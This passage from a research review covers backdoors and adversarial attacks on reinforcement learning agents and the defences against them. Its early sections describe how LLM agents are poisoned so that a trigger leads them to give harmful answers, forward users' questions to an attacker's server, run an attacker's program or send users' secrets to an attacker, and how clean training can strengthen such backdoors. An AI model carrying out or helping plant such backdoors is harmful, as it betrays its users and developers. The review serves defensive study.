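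Guo and colleagues trained five models on mathematics, science and programming. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 60.5–76.3% of the time, compared with 10.7–25.8% for models trained on clean tasks. Without the trigger, the two groups were about equally safe, and the poisoned models were just as good at the tasks. The checker worked as designed, but it scored only the answer to the problem, not the rest of the response.

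### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

The attacks above either corrupt data used in reinforcement learning or rely on a backdoor surviving the training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed that reinforcement learning with clean tasks and rewards can turn an almost undetectable backdoor into a frequent behaviour.

The attacker must be able to poison the model before reinforcement learning and must control an outside server that stays reachable throughout training. In the experiments, the poisoning consisted of adding demonstrations in which the model forwards the user's question to that server. The attacker does not need access to the training tasks, the reward function or the model's weights.

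Lai and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and the closed-weight model Claude Haiku 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in 0–0.2% of cases. At 0.2%, an inspector would have to read about 1,500 responses for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 40–98% on the kinds of input used in training and 13–30% on held-out questions from other datasets. In one run, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps but did so almost every time by step 300.

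The planted behaviour became more common because the server returned correct answers, which earned more reward. Suppose the model writes four responses to a hard question. Three rely on its own reasoning and are wrong, and one uses the server and is right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The response that used the server gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training strongly favours using the server. If all four responses had been right, every advantage would have been zero. Measurements during training support this explanation, since responses that used the server had a higher average advantage before the model began using it more often.

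A version with a trigger was harder to notice. Qwen3-8B's rate of contacting the server rose from about 1% to 30% on held-out prompts that contained the trigger and stayed at zero on prompts without it. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

The server receives every question that the model forwards, so the attacker can collect private data. The server can also insert extra content into its answers. In Qwen3-8B, this raised mentions of one brand of 3D printer from 7% to 68% on 103 held-out questions, even when the model did not contact the server. The same method raised the rate of insecure code from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertising but kept forwarding questions.

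The amplification requires a training environment that allows outside connections and an attacker's server that gives better answers than the model can produce. The server in these experiments held the answers to every training and test question, which an attacker could match only if the developer trained on public datasets. The poisoning rate must also be high enough. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step run on a model with a lower poisoning rate of 2%, the backdoor did not grow. (Elsewhere they put the poisoned share of the demonstrations below 1%, which is difficult to reconcile with 2% being the lower rate.) They think an attacker would find it hard to get the necessary combination of access in practice.

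### Poison in the pretraining text

The attacker with the least access can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such text could make an agent run the attacker's program on a user's computer. They assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the later training. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent.

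In the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Clean models never ran the attacker's command, and poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of cases when the trigger was absent.

An attack counts as successful in the 92.7% figure if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request, so the average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger many times. The 92.7% rate also applies only to a trigger made of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, in this case a file path containing a company's name. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place where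 the agent would read it.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, but this figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not report results for the ordinary-text trigger at these lower rates. Their results therefore do not show that a few hundred documents could plant a dependable backdoor of this kind, although a few hundred were enough for the simpler behaviours that Souly and colleagues studied.

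The success rate with ordinary text rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. If the trend continued, much larger commercial models would be at least as vulnerable, but three small models are weak evidence for that forecast. Rando and Tramèr found no effect of size, and *DPOison-VL* found no steady trend.

### Why some backdoors survive clean training

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, which gives its supplier a chance to plant a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied this case with programming agents. The supplier knows the kind of work the agent will do and the software it will run in, but not the developer's training data. The backdoor makes the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

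Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% in three models, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. The rate rose from 6% to 12% in one test, but with only 100 trials, chance could explain the difference. When the supplier prepared the backdoor to withstand further training, the success rate in one model was 76% at the end, compared with 20% for an ordinary backdoor.

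Taken together, the studies suggest that the effect of clean reinforcement learning depends on how the planted behaviour relates to the reward.

| Study | Planted behaviour | What clean training rewards | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Safe responses | Over 90%, then near zero |
| Zhan and colleagues | Sending secrets to the attacker | Fixing software | 7–20%, then 7–20% |
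| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program | Correct commands | 91.3%, then 92.7% |
| Lai and colleagues | Asking the attacker's server | Correct answers | 0–0.2%, then 40–98% |

Lai and colleagues predict this pattern, in which training suppresses behaviour that lowers the reward, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and amplifies behaviour that raises the reward. The table is consistent with their prediction but does not test it, because the studies used different models and algorithms. A direct test would be to plant the same behaviour in the same model and vary only how much reward it earns. A success rate near zero also does not prove that a backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned preference data could revive a backdoor that clean training had apparently removed.

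Microsoft researchers also treat the supply chain as a threat to agents. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let attackers run code remotely. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A poisoned model therefore need not contain any malicious code, and an ordinary malware scan could miss the backdoor.

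### Less knowledge than in games, but less control

Most attackers who plant backdoors in game and control agents have to tamper with training while it runs, but the attacker in Hu and colleagues' study does not. A language model first learns from text written by strangers, whereas a game agent produces most of its own experience in a simulator, so outsiders can contribute little to it.

Attackers have less control over the poisoning of a language model than of a game agent. With attacks such as SleeperNets, they can adjust the poisoning as a game agent learns, but someone who publishes web pages cannot tell whether a developer has used them, and may wait months to find out whether the backdoor works. Lai and colleagues' attacker has more influence, through the server, and resembles the developer of a doctored simulator in the Daze attack. Both change the results of the agent's actions without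 changing the reward function.

The poisoning rates for the two kinds of agent cannot be compared directly. BadRL's 0.003% is a share of time steps, Rando and Tramèr's 5% is a share of human judgements, and Hu and colleagues' 0.1% is a share of all the pretraining text.

A backdoor is often easier to activate in a language-model agent than in a game agent, because the language model reads web pages and files that other people wrote, and an attacker can put the trigger in one of them. If the trigger is ordinary text, the user may supply it without any help from the attacker.

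## Defences, tested by stronger attacks and by proof

Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, involves attacking the agent while it trains so that it learns to cope. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried it on the one-legged robot Hopper. Attacking half the training steps reduced the agent's return without attacks from 3,168 to 174, and attacking every step reduced it to 6. The defence did not help under attack either, as the strongest attack cut the half-attacked agent's return to 42, compared with 733 for an agent with no defence.

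This is probably because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. A classifier sees the same pictures however badly it performs, but a robot that keeps falling over rarely experiences walking, so training has little good behaviour to reinforce. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to attacks of fixed strength, which can be too destructive in some states and too mild in others. Its method adjusts the strength so that the agent can still earn the worst-case return plus a chosen fraction of the gap between that and the natural return. If the natural return is 100, the worst-case return is 20 and the fraction is one half, the agent can still earn 60. Agents trained with intermediate fractions resisted a wide range of attack strengths and kept their natural performance.

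The attack in the 2020 test was also weak, because it relied on the victim's value function. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported better training results for a similar defence, with a natural return of 2,755 on Hopper, but the worst attack still cut the return to 291. The collapse in natural return therefore depends on the set-up, but neither version of the defence made the robot robust to attack.

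### A penalty for changing the action

The defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 trains the agent on clean observations and penalises it if a permitted false report would change its action. They derived the penalty from their bound on the loss of value. This bound is proportional to the largest change in action probabilities over all the reports in B(s).

1. The policy of a simulated robot is usually a bell curve for each joint. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the spread Σ is the same in every state.
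2. The total variation distance between two such policies is awkward to compute, but it is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.
3. When the spreads are equal, the divergence depends only on how far the mean moves.
4. The bound uses the worst state anywhere. Training cannot visit every state, so the penalty adds up the states in recent episodes instead.

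This gives

penalty = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Suppose a robot has one joint, its action has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the worst false report moves the mean action from 0.2 to 0.4. The penalty for that state is ½ × 0.2²/0.5² = 0.08, so the total variation distance is at most √(0.08/2) = 0.2. Training minimises the usual loss plus κ times the penalty, where κ sets the weight on stability.

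Finding the worst report for every state takes the most computation. A noisy gradient search can look for it but may miss it. Another method is to compute an upper limit on the network's response. If a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, and the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 with an error of up to 0.1 each, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. A program can carry such ranges through the whole network. Convex relaxation, which Zhang and colleagues used, gives tighter limits than this simple arithmetic. The true worst case cannot exceed the upper limit, so reducing that limit also limits the worst case.

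For a DQN agent, the penalty applies when a perturbed observation could bring another action's Q-value close to or above that of the preferred action. With ε at 1/255, agents trained this way scored 21 in Pong and 30 in Freeway, with or without a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. In BankHeist, they scored 1,235 without the attack and 1,232 with it. The attacker had access to the agents' weights, and increasing the attack to 50 steps did not lower the scores further. In Freeway without an attack, the defended agents scored four points less than an undefended agent, which scores 34.

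The simulated robots remained more vulnerable. Under the worst of five attacks, Walker2d's return fell from 4,487 to 2,076 with the defence, compared with a fall from 4,620 to 914 without it. The penalty can also improve performance when there is no attack, as it did for Humanoid, whose return rose from 5,271 to 6,401.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected an error in the bound behind the penalty. The bound's constant should be 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward, which is 200 instead of 182 when γ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1. This makes the bound slightly weaker but does not undermine the penalty, because developers choose κ by experiment.

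### Training against an adversary that learns

The strength of the attack can change how good a defence looks. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on the four-legged robot Ant. The defended agent's return was 4,292 without an attack. It fell 21% to 3,412 under robust Sarsa, the strongest of the older attacks, and 41% to 2,511 under the team's new learned adversary.

A penalty on sensitivity makes the network steadier, but it doesn't train the agent to take a safer route when its position is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed alternating training, which repeats two stages. In the first, the agent was held fixed while an adversary network learned to lower the agent's return by falsifying its observations. In the second, the adversary was held fixed while the agent learned to act on those false observations. They also gave some agents a recurrent network, which carries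 forward a summary of earlier observations and actions, because this history can reveal information missing from a single observation.

The table gives natural returns and the lowest returns under six kinds of attack. Each figure comes from the agent with median robustness among 21 training runs.

| Training | Ant, natural | Ant, worst attack | HalfCheetah, natural | HalfCheetah, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
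| No defence | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Alternating training only | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Alternating training and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| All three | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory did not help without alternating training, presumably because the agent had no false reports to learn from. Alternating training alone did little for Ant, whose 111 readings give the adversary a large space to search. Combining the methods worked best and reduced Ant's natural return by only 6%. A stronger penalty could not replace the combination. On Hopper, raising κ to 1.0 cut the natural return to 1,436 and still left the agent less robust than alternating training did.

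The attacks in this test included hundreds of separate adversaries. Some used the agent's weights, while the learned adversary trained against each agent without access to them. However, the proof that the most damaging attacker needs no memory assumes that the victim has none. The worst attack on an agent with memory is harder to find, so the lowest return found may be further above the true worst case than for an agent without memory.

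Alternating training also requires more interaction with the environment, because the adversary needs its own experience. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts alternating training to agents that learn from a replay buffer. It compares different rates of attack during data collection and suggests that the rate may matter because an agent whose buffer contains only favourable experience learns to handle one attacked step from a stable position, but not a series of them. The paper also tries strengthening the adversary gradually during training.

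### More than two thousand attackers

A learned adversary can fail because of poor training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained 432 versions of the PA-AD attack against each of six defended agents, using different training settings. They found little overlap between agents in the settings that produced the strongest 5% of attacks. An attack tuned against one defence may therefore make another look safer than it is.

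They then tested each defence with 2,328 attackers: 1,296 using PA-AD, 600 using Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary, and 432 using robust Sarsa. The second 2026 paper, on treating robustness as a constraint, used the same number. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200. The table gives the natural return followed by the lowest return for each robot.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
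|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Alternating training, no memory | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL and penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

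The penalty's result on Walker2d is far worse than in 2021, when a similar agent kept 2,908 of its natural return of 4,487. The larger set of attackers may explain part of the difference, but the new agent also had a much higher natural return and came from a new implementation on a newer version of the simulator. Andam and colleagues also found that the original code implemented the noisy gradient search incorrectly, and that later projects had copied the error. The result of 401 had a standard deviation of 2,097, so the attack did not ruin every episode.

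WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate each action's value under the worst attack and steers the policy towards actions that remain good. The method performed poorly alone but well with the penalty. The extra network's estimates could be wrong, and the penalty limits how much an attacker can exploit the policy. Andam and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that contains both terms, which gives a theoretical reason to combine them.

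Advis, the method in the importance-sampling paper, avoids the extra network. It computes how far a permitted perturbation could lower the probability of a good action or raise that of a bad one, then reweights episodes the agent has already played so that they represent play under attack. If the agent chose two good actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and an attack could lower both to 0.4, the episode's weight is (0.4/0.5) × (0.4/0.8) = 0.4. Over many steps these weights can shrink towards zero or grow very large, so Advis uses short stretches of play and increases the attack budget gradually.

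The RaC methods set a limit on how much return the agent may lose under attack, such as 20% of its natural return, and adjust the penalty's weight during training. The weight rises when an estimated bound on the loss exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. A stricter limit can do worse. Under the robust Sarsa attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial kept a return of 4,680 with a 20% limit and 888 with a 10% limit.

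RaC-SA has the best worst-case result on HalfCheetah, Advis on Hopper and RaC-Radial on Walker2d. Compared with the penalty alone, Advis loses about 1,500 points of natural return on Walker2d and RaC-Radial loses about 540, while both lose more than 900 on Hopper. Under attack on Walker2d, RaC-Radial's return is more than twice that of Advis.

The ranking can also depend on how many attackers the score includes. On Walker2d, Advis does much better than the penalty against the single worst attacker, but worse on average against the worst 10% of attackers. The single worst result matters more for a robot that could injure someone.

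Training takes less time than testing. Training on HalfCheetah took 2.2 hours with the penalty, 2.5 hours with RaC-SA and 1.7 hours with Advis, at comparable batch sizes. Testing one method on one robot against all the attackers took about 1,382 processor-hours. A developer without that much processor time has to use fewer attackers and may overestimate the agent's robustness. Even the larger test covers only three robots, controlled by small networks that take in low-dimensional readings rather than images.

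### Filtering or detecting false observations

Some defences clean up the policy's input without changing the policy itself. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for an agent driving on a simulated motorway. One adds random noise, another uses a network trained to reconstruct clean observations, and the last removes patterns that rarely occur in normal driving. The agent acts on the average of their outputs.

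Without an attack, the undefended agent's average reward was 30.63. The fast gradient sign method lowered it to 5.87. Each filter alone raised it only to about 7, but the ensemble raised it to 18.38 and cut the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09. In an easier merging task, the reward returned almost to normal.

This attacker knew the policy's weights but ignored the filters. An attacker who knew about them could include them in the gradient calculation and average over the random noise. The noise filter also lets the original perturbation through, so about a third of it would remain even if the other two filters removed it completely. Mohan and colleagues do not report how the ensemble drives without an attack, so any loss of natural return is unknown.

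Observations arrive in sequence, so a detector can compare each one with a prediction based on earlier ones. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to predict the current game image from earlier images and actions. The detector runs the policy on both the predicted and the observed image and compares the action probabilities. For example, if the policy gives "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the predicted image, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the observed one, the absolute differences sum to 1.4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the agent uses the predicted image instead, so it can keep playing.

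In five Atari games, this method compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time, and it preserved much of the agent's return when a large share of steps was attacked. The attacker used ε = 0.003 and had full knowledge of the policy, but again did not know about the defence. The detector also needs accurate predictions, which are easier to get in Atari than on an open road.

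Lin and colleagues described two ways an informed attacker might respond. It could start early, so that the images used for prediction are already false, or design perturbations that fool the prediction network and the policy at once. They argued that starting early would make the attack easier to spot, and that nobody had yet shown the second approach to be possible. The later SHIFT-I attack weakens this argument because it produces a continuous sequence of plausible false images, which a detector that checks each image against the previous ones could miss. Researchers had also bypassed ten detectors for image classifiers by 2017, using attacks designed to evade them.

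### Certificates for actions

Testing a defence can show only that particular attacks failed, while a certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence.

The ranges used to compute the penalty can also certify an action. If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible value of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the share of actions during play for which this holds, at ε = 1/255.

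| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty computed by gradient search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty computed by convex relaxation | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

If every action in an episode is certified, the attacker cannot change the episode, so the return is certified too. A single uncertified action breaks this guarantee, because the attacker may use it to steer the agent into unchecked states. At BankHeist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would contain about 16 uncertified actions.

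An action without a certificate may still withstand attack. The Pong agent trained by gradient search scored 21 under attack despite having no certified actions. In RoadRunner, 50 steps of projected gradient descent did not lower the return, although more than half the actions had no certificate. Either the computed ranges are too wide there, or a better attack exists.

The certified budget of 1/255, about 0.004, is larger than the 0.001 used in the first Atari attacks, but other attacks used more: 0.01 for the universal patterns, 8/255 for SEBA and 15/255 for the gradient attack in the driving simulator. SHIFT has no such limit, so these certificates do not apply to it. They also do not protect against a visible backdoor trigger, which can change a few pixels from black to white.

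### Certificates for the return

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks, because the environment's response is too complex to bound. In 2021, Wu, Li and colleagues showed in *CROP* how to compute one using randomised smoothing, though the guarantees weaken as the attack budget grows.

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an observation and averages the Q-values. The average changes slowly as the observation changes, which makes it possible to calculate a safe radius. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change under any perturbation with an l2 norm below

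r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.05 × (0.84 − 0.25), or about 0.029.

This radius is small for an agent that sees 28,224 numbers. A perturbation that changes every number by ε has an l2 norm of 168ε, so the certificate covers such a change only up to ε = 0.00018. Certifying changes up to ε = 1/255 with the same Q-values would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.2, more than twice the full brightness range. Noise that strong would obscure the game image and bring the Q-values closer together, which would shrink the radius. In practice, the certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because the agent estimates the averages from a limited number of noisy copies.

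To bound the return, one CROP method treats the whole episode as a single long input and adds noise at every step. If the attacker can add a perturbation with l2 norm ε at each of H steps, the expected return of the noisy agent falls by at most

(highest return − lowest return) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ.

In a Pong game of 1,000 decisions with σ = 0.1, this bound is about 10,600ε. Returns range over 42 points, so the bound is uninformative when ε exceeds 0.004, which is roughly a change of one brightness level in one pixel. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and also give a tighter one for percentiles of the return.

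Their other approach finds every action an attacker could induce at each state, follows all the resulting paths and takes the lowest return. This gives an absolute bound for the smoothed agent, but the search can grow quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce more than a million paths. Wu and colleagues tested CROP on nine training methods in two Atari games, a motorway simulator and CartPole. The certified returns were often close to the returns under actual attacks of the same size, so the bounds can be tight within the budgets they cover. In Pong, the safe radius rose and fell periodically.

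Average return may be the wrong quantity to protect if rare failures are very harmful. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certification to agents whose objective accounts for such risks.

### Certificates against poisoned datasets

A different kind of certificate proves a limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing the training data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides an offline dataset into separate parts, trains an agent on each, and has the agents vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each recorded episode to a part based only on that episode's contents, so changing one episode does not move the others.

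The budget K counts episodes added or removed, so replacing an episode counts as two changes. K changes can corrupt at most K agents, and each corrupted agent can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up. The leading action is therefore safe if it is ahead by more than 2K votes. If 35 of 50 agents vote "up" and 15 vote "down", the lead is 20, so the vote withstands nine changes. An attacker could add nine false episodes, or replace four real ones, without changing the result.

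The attacker may know everything about the training method and may write any episode. Most poisoning experiments assume a weaker attacker, but this guarantee covers at most 24 changes, even if all 50 agents agree. Replacing 1% of a dataset of 10,000 episodes takes 200 changes (100 removals and 100 additions), about eight times as many. Guaranteeing safety against that would require at least 401 agents in complete agreement, each trained on only about 25 episodes. Agents trained on so little data would probably play badly and disagree more often.

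The agents may disagree at critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. COPA can add up their votes over several recent states, assuming that good actions change slowly. This can increase the winning action's lead, but a corrupted agent may also change its vote in each of those states. In tests with three offline training algorithms, voting over time significantly improved the certificates.

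COPA can also certify a lower limit on the return by tracing the actions that poisoned votes could produce. For voting over a fixed number of states, computing the exact limit is NP-complete, so the method uses an estimate that may be too low but is still valid. These guarantees apply to offline learning and do not cover an attacker who poisons play as the agent learns, or one who edits the trained network.

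### Removing a backdoor

An owner who suspects a backdoor in a trained agent can look for the trigger or for unusual activity inside the network. SHINE uses explanations of the policy's decisions to identify the likely trigger, then retrains the agent to ignore it. Activation-space methods compare the network's internal activity with its activity on clean observations and treat a large difference as a sign of a trigger.

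Both approaches need evidence that a careful attacker can try to hide. The trigger may never appear while the owner is looking for it. A trigger that resembles ordinary observations may also produce ordinary internal activity. A hidden unit that responds only to a checkerboard stays at zero on clean images, so recordings of clean play would not reveal what it does. Removing units that stay at zero on clean images might get rid of this simple backdoor, but the attacker could put the behaviour in units the agent also needs.

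A defence that assumes the backdoor came from poisoned training may also miss one planted later. Vyas and colleagues evaded two defences with InfrectroRL, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing the trained agent's weights. Even retraining from scratch does not help if the backdoor is in the training software.

### Why hiding the weights gives little protection

Keeping the weights secret stops an attacker from computing exact gradients, but a learned adversary doesn't need them.

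The large tests in 2026 show that the weights can matter little to such an attacker. In the importance-sampling paper, which covered six defences on three robots, the learned adversary did more damage than either white-box attack in 7 of 18 cases, including the fall from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d. The learned adversary made 600 attempts per agent, compared with 1,728 for the two white-box attacks combined.

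An owner can limit how many episodes an attacker runs with the agent, but someone who buys a robot may be able to run it in private without extracting its weights.

In their work on CROP, Wu and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A cryptographic system built this way still depends on a secret key, which its owner can replace if it leaks. An agent's weights make a poor key, because each action reveals something about them, and replacing them means training a new agent that may have the same weakness.
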